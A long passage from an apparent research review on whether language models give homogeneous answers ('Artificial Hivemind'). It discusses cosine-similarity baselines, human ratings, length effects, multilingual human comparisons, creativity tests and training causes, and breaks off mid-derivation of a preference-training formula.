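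Using a fixed number of groups is a weakness. If nearly all the answers to a prompt compare time to a river, dividing them into five groups will separate some river metaphors from others and count them as different ideas, which raises the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that finer groupings tend to do this. Using three or eight groups instead changed the median only to 0.715 or 0.728, respectively, but even three groups are too many when the answers share one idea.

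The second version used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, instead of embeddings to decide which ideas differ. The model read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer to one core idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703. As far as the published method shows, no person checked the boundaries between ideas in either version. Still, the two results are close enough to make 0.7 a much more believable baseline than 0.11.

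| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 (%) | Above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61 | 32 |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54 | 20 |
| Same model, any idea, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | 81 | 61.2 |

Pairs of answers by the same model exceed a similarity score of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs of answers with different ideas. At a threshold of 0.7, they exceed it only 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models' answers converge, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

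The size of the excess is uncertain. The different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models with 50 answers each, so nearly all of them pair answers from two different models. The 61.2% describes answers from one model, so some of the excess may come from that model's usual phrasing or layout. The percentages may also measure different things. Jiang and colleagues describe the min-p figure as a share of "response pairs", but it may be a share of per-prompt averages, because their main test counted prompts by their average similarity.

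Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether a model's style raises similarity between answers on different topics and found that it hardly does. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Style could still raise similarity between answers on the same topic, and the researchers say that only human-written answers could settle whether it does.

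The baseline also varies widely between prompts. With the embedding groups, it ranges from 0.26 to 0.90, and the middle half of the prompts fall between 0.61 and 0.80. On 11 of the 50 prompts, different ideas typically score above 0.8. On the prompt with the lowest baseline, an average of 0.6 would already suggest a lot of repetition. Counting the prompts on which a model scores above 0.8 therefore combines prompts where that score suggests a lot of repetition with prompts where different ideas typically score that high.

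Cosine similarity carries some information about whether two answers share an idea, but it is a poor way to classify any particular pair. Given two pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that shares an idea and one that does not, the pair with the shared idea has the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure relies on a language model's labels of which pairs share an idea.

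In their revised text, Jiang and colleagues present the cross-prompt figure only as a reference for scale, and they do not appear to have published a fuller reply. On that reading, the figure shows that unrelated texts score 0.1 to 0.2, but the claim that a score of 0.8 means repeated ideas needs other support. NoveltyBench provides some, because its counts of distinct answers do not depend on a cosine threshold.

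### What an average hides

Even with a good baseline, one average cannot describe how the answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives 50 answers to a prompt. Forty share one idea, and any two of those have a similarity of 0.85. The other ten each have an idea of their own, and every pair that includes one of them has a similarity of 0.70. The forty answers make 780 pairs, which leaves 445 of the 1,225. The average is

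(780 × 0.85 + 445 × 0.70) / 1225 ≈ 0.80

A second model that gave fifty loose rewordings of one idea, with a similarity of 0.80 for every pair, would have the same average. A user who asked several times would have a fair chance of getting a new idea from the first model but no chance of getting one from the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues make this objection and suggest looking at the share of answers that each idea receives. They summarize the shares with an effective number of ideas:

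effective number = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, and rare ideas add little. The table gives the effective number for the two sets above and for a third set, in which two ideas have 25 answers each. The similarities in the third set are again 0.85 within an idea and 0.70 between ideas.

| Set of 50 answers | Average similarity | Ideas | Largest share (%) | Effective number |
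|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rewordings of one idea | 0.80 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| One common idea and ten rare ones | 0.80 | 11 | 80 | 2.6 |
| Two equally common ideas | 0.77 | 2 | 50 | 2.0 |

Average similarity ranks the set with two ideas as more varied than the set with eleven. That ranking is defensible for someone who asks once, because the chance of getting the most common idea is 50% with the first set and 80% with the second. For someone who wants to see everything the model might suggest, the ranking should be reversed. The effective number can also mislead, so Schaeffer and colleagues read it together with the largest share.

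The example also shows how narrow the useful part of the scale is. If answers score 0.85 when they share an idea and 0.70 when they don't, complete repetition and complete variety are only 0.15 apart. Rewording a prompt lowered the average by 0.04 in the test by Jiang and colleagues, and the more open prompts scored about 0.04 lower than the rest. Each difference is about a quarter of that 0.15 range. The fraction is only a rough guide because the 0.85 is an assumption, but small differences in average cosine deserve more attention than they usually get.

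### What readers notice

Experiments can test whether cosine similarity matches people's sense of similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an early one, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2021), in which cosine similarity from Sentence-BERT was the best automatic measure of variety in content but did worse than human raters. The measure also became less accurate when the texts no longer differed in form, which suggests that it partly relied on differences in wording.

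In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with answers from Infinity-Chat. They chose 90 pairs of answers to the same prompt, covering a broad range of embedding similarity but leaving out the most and least similar 5%. Few pairs differed in features such as headings, bullet points and stock opening phrases, so the researchers edited some pairs to add such differences while trying to keep the meaning.

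Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the pairs of answers, with three raters per pair. In the first round, they scored overall similarity from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). The next day, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, which covers layout, sentence construction and tone. They did not receive the second set of instructions until after the first round, so the distinction between meaning and form could not influence their first ratings.

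Meaning mattered most to the overall ratings. Its rank correlation with them was 0.714 after controlling for form, compared with 0.326 for form after controlling for meaning. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Qiu and colleagues then compared the ratings with automatic measures:

| Measure | Correlation with perceived meaning |
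|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of whole answers | 0.417 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.525 |
| Shared phrases of up to four words (BLEU) | 0.538 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.606 |

The correlation between embedding similarity and the form ratings was only 0.140, which was not statistically significant. The best predictor of the form ratings, at 0.590, was whether the two answers matched in having or not having a list.

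Sentence-level matching uses the same embedding model as the first row of the table, but compares the answers sentence by sentence:

1. For each sentence in answer A, find the most similar sentence in answer B, and average these similarities to get P.
2. Do the same from B to A to get R.
3. Combine the two as 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose A has two sentences and B has one. A's first sentence matches B's at 0.9, while its second makes a point that B leaves out and scores only 0.5. Then P is 0.7, R is 0.9 and the combined score is about 0.79. Sentence matching lowers the score because A's second sentence has no close match in B. A whole-answer embedding might miss the extra point if it concerns the same subject.

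A whole-answer similarity score can be high even when two answers on the same topic contradict each other. For one pair in the study, the prompt asked for an example of a linear graph in graph theory, meaning a set of points joined in a line. One answer correctly explained that each end point has one connection. The other, which was far shorter, stated that every point has two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts that answer's own example. The embedding similarity was 0.852, while people gave the pair average ratings of 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

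The ratings for that pair's meaning were 4, 3 and 2, and such disagreement was common. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. Noise in the ratings lowers every correlation with them, so 0.417 probably understates how well embeddings capture meaning. But the same noise affects sentence-level matching, so it cannot easily explain why that method did better. Qiu and colleagues describe the gap only as a numerical difference, and with 90 pairs, some of it could be due to chance.

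The study used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model from Alibaba, whereas Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Two other embedding models gave similar results when compared with the automatic measures on 500 pairs, so the pattern is not specific to Qwen's model, but the study has no direct result for OpenAI's. For anyone asking whether models offer the same ideas, the score's insensitivity to form is arguably an advantage, since formatting such as bullet points is not part of the ideas, but its modest correlation with meaning is a more serious problem.

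Formatting can still affect how similar two answers seem to readers. The researchers prepared three extra pairs with dissimilar content and gave both answers in each pair the same kinds of formatting. People rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity, but as equally or slightly more similar overall. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they suggest that some of the sameness users experience comes from layout, which embedding scores largely leave out.

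### Similar content in different words

The same study compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar and formatting. Qiu and colleagues took 300 prompts from Infinity-Chat, 50 from each of its six categories, and removed requests for a particular style or format. After they discarded faulty answers, 279 prompts had at least 30 answers left from every model.

The measures have different units, so they needed a common scale. For each measure, they calculated three average distances. D_intra is the distance between answers by the same model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between answers by different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn from all models and prompts. For embeddings, distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The normalized score is

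N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

A score of 1 means that answers by different models are as close to each other as repeated answers by one model. A score of 0 means that they are as far apart as random answers. For embeddings, the distances are 0.101 within models, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs:

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.91

The published value is 0.905, calculated from unrounded distances.

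For opening phrases, the measure records only whether an answer begins with a stock remark such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". The distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has such an opening and the other doesn't. It is 0.068 within models, 0.324 between models and 0.357 for random pairs:

N = (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) ≈ 0.11

The published value here is 0.115. A model nearly always does the same thing at the start of its answers to a given prompt, but another model may well do the opposite.

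| Measure | Within models | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Longest shared word sequence | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared phrases | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
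| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues summarize this as models saying similar things in different words. Across the six categories of prompts, responses scored high on both measures of content similarity and much lower on both measures of shared wording. Someone who asked two of these models the same question would probably notice differences in length and layout before differences in substance.

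Different models word their answers differently, but one model's repeated answers also share little exact wording. The distance for shared phrases is 0.837 between answers from the same model and 0.939 between answers from different models. Length and formatting change most from one model to another. Two answers by different models differ in length by about 1,500 characters on average, three times as much as two answers by the same model, and they are five times as likely to differ in whether they use headings.

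The embedding result, N = 0.905, also depends heavily on D_random, the distance between randomly paired answers. Most of these pairs answer different prompts, so this is much the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Answers by different models are 74% farther apart than answers by one model, but that gap looks small next to the large distance between unrelated answers. If D_random were 0.30, roughly the distance between different ideas in the re-analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, N would fall to about 0.62. The 0.30 comes from another embedding model, so the calculation only illustrates how sensitive N is to D_random.

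Qiu and colleagues treat N as a way to rank the measures and advise reading it alongside the distances. They note that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for features that barely depend on the prompt, such as stock openings. Most of the 18 models are small open ones, and the three commercial services they added are lightweight versions, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Larger models may behave differently. The team also tracked how these distances changed between releases and found that the trend depends on the measure used.

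### How text length changes the score

Average cosine similarity can change with text length, even if the content stays the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, demonstrated this with 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words. They cut each comment to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and calculated the average similarity at each length, so the commenters and topics were the same each time.

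| Embedding model | Average cosine at 10 words | Average cosine at 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. Unlike DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet were trained specifically to compare sentences. BGE still changed the most, so that training does not reliably prevent the problem.

The arithmetic of the average helps to explain it. If s is the sum of n embeddings, each of length 1, the mean pairwise cosine is

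H = (|s|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The squared length of s includes each embedding's dot product with itself, which is 1, so subtracting n leaves only the pairs of different embeddings. For a large set, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Anything that shifts all the embeddings toward a common direction makes that average longer and raises H, even if it has nothing to do with meaning. In DeBERTa and BGE, the embeddings of longer comments were closer to the common direction.

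This effect had misled one of the two researchers, Liu, in an earlier study. It reported that comments by conservative users in one political forum had become more alike after December 2022, relative to their previous trend, while comments by liberal users in another forum changed much less. But the conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. Similarity had fallen as the comments got shorter, so when their length stopped falling, similarity did too, and the comments seemed to be becoming more alike relative to the earlier trend.

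To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of date, topic or author. The shuffled data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. Liu and Shu found a similar result on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where answers on two technical sites seemed to become more alike after the release of ChatGPT. Those answers had also grown longer, and random answers of matching length showed an increase in similarity at least as large.

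To compare texts of similar length, they propose sorting the texts into five bands by word count, calculating the average cosine within each band, and giving the five averages equal weight. With this correction, the difference between the political groups was no longer statistically significant with any of the three embedding models.

Centring, a common alternative, can distort results. It subtracts the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding, then rescales the remainder to length 1. When a text is close to the average, the remainder is small, so rescaling magnifies noise. Liu and Shu tested centring on 293 short stories from an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which writers who received an idea from an AI model produced more similar stories. That finding held with all three embedding models before centring, but reversed with all three afterwards.

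It is unclear how much of this applies to the Artificial Hivemind. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that measure similarity with embeddings, and saw little risk in those that use a commercial embedding model and compare texts from a single period. The main test by Jiang and colleagues does both. The risk is greater in comparisons over time or between sets of texts with unequal lengths.

Answer length can also affect rankings of individual models, because some models write much longer answers than others. If similarity scores from text-embedding-3-small rose with length, as BGE's do on Reddit, a model that wrote long answers would appear more repetitive than one that wrote short ones. If it behaved like mpnet, the ranking would barely change. Liu and Shu did not test text-embedding-3-small, but anyone with the existing answers could cut them to several lengths and recalculate the average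 similarities. Until someone does, small differences in similarity between models that write at different lengths are hard to interpret.

### Different tasks, different kinds of variety

All of these measures apply one definition of similarity to every prompt. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the definition should depend on what the user asked for. Two solutions to a maths problem should reach the same result, but it may help to see different methods. Stories with the same plot are much the same even if they share few words. The paper therefore divides requests into eight types and states which differences matter for each.

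They tested whether the definitions for each type of task match people's own sense of "different", using 105 pairs of answers by GPT-4o, 15 for each of seven types. They left out maths problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them. Eleven people marked each pair as "same" or "different" with only a general instruction to consider whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. Another eleven followed the definition for the type of task. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions seem close to what people already have in mind.

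The last two columns of the table show how strongly embedding distance and three LLM judges given the task's definition correlate with the first group's votes.

| Task | Example | Difference that matters | Embeddings | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | 0.82 | 1.00 |
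| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | Another outcome | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Problem with a definite solution | How many divisors 196 has | Another method | not tested | not tested |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another strategy | 0.66 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Facts about society and history | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
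| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Embeddings did worst on questions with one correct answer. Two statements of the same fact can differ in wording or detail, which changes their cosine similarity but doesn't matter to someone who wanted the fact. Overall, embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with people's votes, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for the judges. The NoveltyBench classifier, although trained for this judgement, reached only 0.60.

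The 0.78 came from an easier task than the 0.417 that Qiu and colleagues found. Jain and colleagues asked only for "same" or "different", and they produced many of their pairs by telling GPT-4o to vary its answer, so the contrasts were probably clearer. Qiu and colleagues asked for finer distinctions and left out the most and least similar pairs. The two studies also used different embedding models. The results suggest that cosine similarity separates near-copies from plainly different answers reasonably well but is much less reliable for ranking the cases in between.

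The judges also had an advantage because Jain and colleagues told GPT-4o to vary its answers in a specific way that suited the task, and the judges looked for that same kind of variety. Answers in ordinary use may differ in less clear-cut ways.

For creative writing, the most common kind of request in Infinity-Chat, the judges were not clearly better than embeddings. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.87, but GPT-4o (0.74) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.67) were below the 0.79 for embeddings. These scores come from 15 pairs, so a few different votes could change the order. People also agreed least about this type of task, with 74% of their labels matching, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer. Variety in jokes and stories is hard to measure partly because readers disagree about when two of them are the same.

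## Model answers compared with human answers

Most English speakers asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" would write "bee". Schaeffer and colleagues use the phrase to argue that people repeat each other too, so even identical answers from two models prove little on their own. Similarly, people have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing so may have collapsed onto one idea or may be reproducing a human habit quite accurately. To find out which, researchers need to know how often people given the same prompt choose the river.

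Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of model answers but no answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which crowd workers answered three prompts, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. NoveltyBench includes human answers, but only from its eight researchers.

### Human answers in 13 languages

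*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) uses existing human answers from OpenAssistant2, a public set of 135,174 chat messages in 28 languages that about 13,500 volunteers contributed to train chatbots. The researchers sampled 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human replies.

They then had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer each of the 390 prompts 50 times. The models belong to five families (OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse) and range from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. They used the same sampling settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues did in their main test.

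| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The human average is close to the baseline of about 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes that baseline more believable.

The largest gap in the table, 0.200, is between one model and several people. Some of that gap probably exists only because the human answers came from different people. One person who answered the same prompt 50 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, would probably also return to favourite ideas and phrases, but nobody can run that test. Davey and colleagues chose this comparison because most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. The comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much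 variety users encounter, but it can't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would.

Comparing different models with different people is fairer. The gap in similarity is then 0.093 (95% confidence interval 0.078 to 0.108), a little under half of the larger gap. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than those of different people. Switching models does add some variety, since answers from two models were less alike than repeated answers from one model on all 390 prompts.

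All eight exceptional pairs involve Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest models in their families. Outside English, these models often produce incoherent strings of characters. These strings tend to have little in common, so the embedding method scores them as varied.

Basque is the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Repeated answers by one model were still more alike than the human answers, but the gap was only 0.076, compared with 0.251 in English and 0.270 in Russian. Incoherent output may explain part of this, because Basque is one of the three languages that the models translate into worst. The Basque prompts may also have allowed fewer kinds of answer, since volunteers wrote the prompts separately in each language.

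### Checking the gap with other measures

Embedding models learn mostly from certain languages, so one trained mainly on English might place all Basque or Japanese texts close together. Davey and colleagues therefore repeated the same-model comparison with two other embedding models and with a measure that uses no embeddings.

The measure without embeddings splits each answer into overlapping four-character sequences, then divides the number of distinct sequences that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For example, "river" contains "rive" and "iver", while "rivers" also contains "vers". The two words share two of three sequences, so they score 0.67. The method works for Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

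| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embedding | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 embedding | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 |
| Shared character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Shared character sequences, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The gap is positive in all 13 languages on every measure, although for Basque it almost disappears on shared character sequences (0.001).

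The rows with shortened answers test the effect of length. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers (an average of 2,337 characters, compared with 585), and longer texts can score as more alike for reasons unrelated to their ideas. Limiting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap. But this shortened 80% of the model answers and only 38% of the human ones, so the test mostly compares complete human answers with the openings of model answers, which may be the most standard part of a model's text.

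Five of the Qwen3 models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the similarity calculation included this text. For these models, the first 500 characters may contain little of the actual answer. This makes the Qwen3 scores harder to interpret, but it can't explain the overall result, because all five model families had a significant gap.

Davey and colleagues calculated the comparison between different models and different people only with OpenAI's embedding model and only on full-length answers, so it has had none of these checks. This result is the most relevant to the Artificial Hivemind, but it is smaller and less certain than the same-model result.

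Three human answers per prompt are enough for a fair average over 390 prompts, but the score for any single prompt is noisy. Three answers are also too few to show whether people have a dominant answer, as the models do with the river. The paper introducing the OpenAssistant project dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, and any volunteers who pasted in chatbot answers would have made the human baseline too high. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and the study includes no closed models such as GPT or Claude.

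### Similarity and command of a language

Davey and colleagues also looked for reasons the same-model gap varies. They had 21 of the models translate 1,012 sentences from English into each of the other 12 languages and scored the translations against reference versions. A model whose score was one standard deviation higher had a gap about 0.036 larger. The number of tokens a text needs in a language, the variety of the language's word forms, and the number of Wikipedia articles in it did not reliably predict the gap.

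The link comes from differences between models working in the same language, and it vanished when the researchers averaged the scores by language. The result therefore doesn't show that answers are more repetitive in well-supported languages than in poorly supported ones.

Incoherent text could also create the link between better command of a language and less variety, because a model that is weak in a language may produce nonsense that passes for variety. Davey and colleagues removed 22 model-language pairs in which more than a fifth of the answers were not in the right language, and the link remained. But this filter may miss garbled text that still looks like the right language, such as Basque. Models that translate well may also be larger or more heavily trained, which could explain the link. The researchers do not claim that better command of a language causes the loss of variety.

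### Standard creativity tests

An earlier study did include closed models and recruited its own participants. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and models three tests that psychologists use to measure creativity:

- The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an everyday object, here a book, fork, table, hammer or pair of pants.
- Forward Flow starts with a word, such as "snow", and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind.
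- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

These tests produce short answers in a fixed format, so writing style affects the comparison less than it would in stories. Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people through Prolific and removed 12 who answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. They tested 22 models, but their main statistics use only seven, each from a different developer, because models from one family might resemble each other. The seven include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B.

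The originality score measures how far an answer moves from its starting word or, in the last test, how far apart the ten words are. Group variety is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the answers of different people, or of different models.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Group variety, models | Group variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
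| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual models scored slightly higher than individual people on two of the three tests and slightly lower on the third, but the models varied much less as a group on all three. Both can be true because the originality score is calculated separately for each respondent. If seven models all listed the same ten unrelated words, each list would get the same high score even though the group had no variety.

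Wenger and Kenett compare different models with different people throughout, unlike the same-model comparison by Davey and colleagues. But seven models give only 21 pairs per prompt, so the averages depend heavily on Wenger and Kenett's choice of models.

Length also affected this comparison. The models' lists of uses were wordier than people's until the researchers changed the prompt. In a stricter check, they kept only single-word uses, and group variety was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This roughly halved the gap, from 0.279 to 0.142. The models still varied less, but much of the original difference may come from how they phrased their uses.

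The researchers also worried that some participants had used a chatbot, so they compared the participants' answers with those from earlier studies that used the same tests before chatbots were common. The earlier answers varied somewhat more on alternative uses and somewhat less on the other two tests, so the new participants do not look unusual. Chatbot use would also have made the human answers more alike, which would have narrowed the gap with the models.

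The journal *PNAS Nexus* published a later version of the study in March 2026, under the title *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

### Tests on later models

Later studies differ from Wenger and Kenett on individual scores. Wenger and Kenett found that people scored higher than models on word-association chains, but *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found that leading models now match the average person. The best people still beat the best models. On the unrelated-words test, models scored higher in Wenger and Kenett's study, but *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a much larger study, with 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers, in which people did slightly better on average. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions mainly to differences in method.

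Later evidence on group variety mostly agrees with Wenger and Kenett. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models from six developers for numbers that the law leaves to judgement, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. Each model answered each of 25 such questions 20 times. The researchers also surveyed 500 people. About half gave the amount they considered reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Because the answers are numbers, they can be compared without embeddings.

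The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions. Patel and colleagues describe the spread with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an answer and the group's median, and list it for 22 questions. Of those 22, the models' answers were closer together on 13, people's on five, and the two groups tied on four.

At least half of the model answers put the price of a permit for a demonstration in a public park at exactly $50, while people's answers typically differed from their median by $75. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as a landlord's notice. But the models' answers varied more than people's on how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. They typically differed from their median by 60 days, compared with eight days for people. The median answer was 90 days for models and 10 days for people.

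This study pools 20 repetitions from each model, so the narrow spread of the model answers reflects similarity both within and between models. Giving a single number is also a much smaller task than writing a story or a metaphor. But the study covers closed models that Davey and colleagues left out, and the exceptions in its results suggest that models' lack of variety depends partly on the question.

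### Texts that people write with a model

All these comparisons use texts that people and models wrote separately. Someone who writes with a model decides what to ask, which suggestions to accept and how much to change, so models can give similar answers without making their users' finished texts similar. Conversely, people who all use the same model may produce similar texts even if other models would have suggested something else.

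In the best-known experiment on this question, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from GPT-4 made writers' stories more alike. According to Wenger and Kenett, those stories were also more creative than the ones people wrote alone.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) describes two other early experiments with similar results. In one, Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, produced less varied essays as a group. In the other, Anderson and colleagues found that individual ChatGPT users had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model gave different users similar suggestions.

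The groups with the narrower results each used a single model or service, so these experiments could not show whether a wider choice of models would have restored the variety. Wenger and Kenett designed their study to test this. Their results, and the between-model figures from Davey and colleagues, suggest that a wider choice would restore only some of the variety.

In a much larger test, Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, using three different prompts for each. One prompt asked the model only to improve the essay, another to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and a third to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then rated several structural features from 1 to 5 in all 6,875 essays, which included the originals and 1,375 essays that GPT-5-mini wrote by itself.

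The clearest change was in cohesion, meaning how well the parts of an essay connect. When the prompt asked only for improvement, the standard deviation of the cohesion scores fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share of the variance that disappeared is

1 − 0.22² / 0.47² ≈ 0.78

The other two prompts removed about 68% and 69%. Much of this narrowing came from the less cohesive essays improving more, which a teacher might welcome. The least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

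The essays became more varied in how many viewpoints they considered. The variance in depth of argument fell by about half with the two vaguer prompts but rose by 89% when the prompt asked for a stronger argument.

The ratings are a weak point because GPT-5 scored revisions written by a smaller model from the same company. If GPT-5 gave nearly every tidy essay a 4 for cohesion, the scores would converge even if the essays still differed in ways a teacher would notice.

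The researchers sent finished essays to the model and kept whatever came back, without involving any students in the revisions, so the study measures what happens when people accept a full rewrite unread. Inoshita and colleagues point out that students might reject some suggestions and keep more of their own structure, or drift closer to the model's style over several rounds of revision.

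## Where the similarity arises in training and how it has changed across releases

Answers from different models are usually more alike than answers from different people, even though competing companies build their models separately. Jiang and colleagues found that different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

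They also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each prompt from the 1,250 given by their 25 main models. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model had repeated its own distinct answer, all 50 would have come from one model, whereas 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. Models' answers therefore differ somewhat, but close matches between models are common.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish a cause. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other companies' models, but note that companies keep the details of their training private. The main candidates, which could all contribute, are:

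- Shared web text: developers train on much the same web pages, so their models learn the same common answers.
- Other models' output: developers may train on answers that other models wrote, and several developers may use the same source.
- Preference training: rewarding the answers that score highest moves probability towards a few of them.
- Raters' liking for familiar text: people who compare answers may favour the more conventional one, and preference training then passes on their taste.

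Shared web text can explain which answer models give most often, but not why they rarely give any other. If web text compares time to a river more often than to anything else, every model trained on it should give that comparison a high probability. But a model that matched the frequencies in web text would also produce the rarer comparisons fairly often.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the NoveltyBench team) tested this by asking models to name a US state. The models kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for many states with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Later training had therefore probably narrowed the model's ordinary answers without erasing the wider range it had learned from the web.

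### How a taste for familiar text could narrow answers

Zhang and colleagues think much of this narrowing comes from the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters with these tendencies would favour conventional answers even when other answers are just as good.

To work out the consequences, Zhang and colleagues assume that a reward model trained on such ratings gives answer y the score

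score(y) = quality(y) + α log P(y)

Here P(y) is the probability that the base model (the model before post-training) gives to the answer y. It stands in for how typical the text is. α is the strength of the raters' bias, and is zero if they don't care about typicality. The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out later.

A common form of preference training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The penalty has a weight β, so a small β lets training change the model more. The best possible solution to this problem is a known result:

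P_new(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

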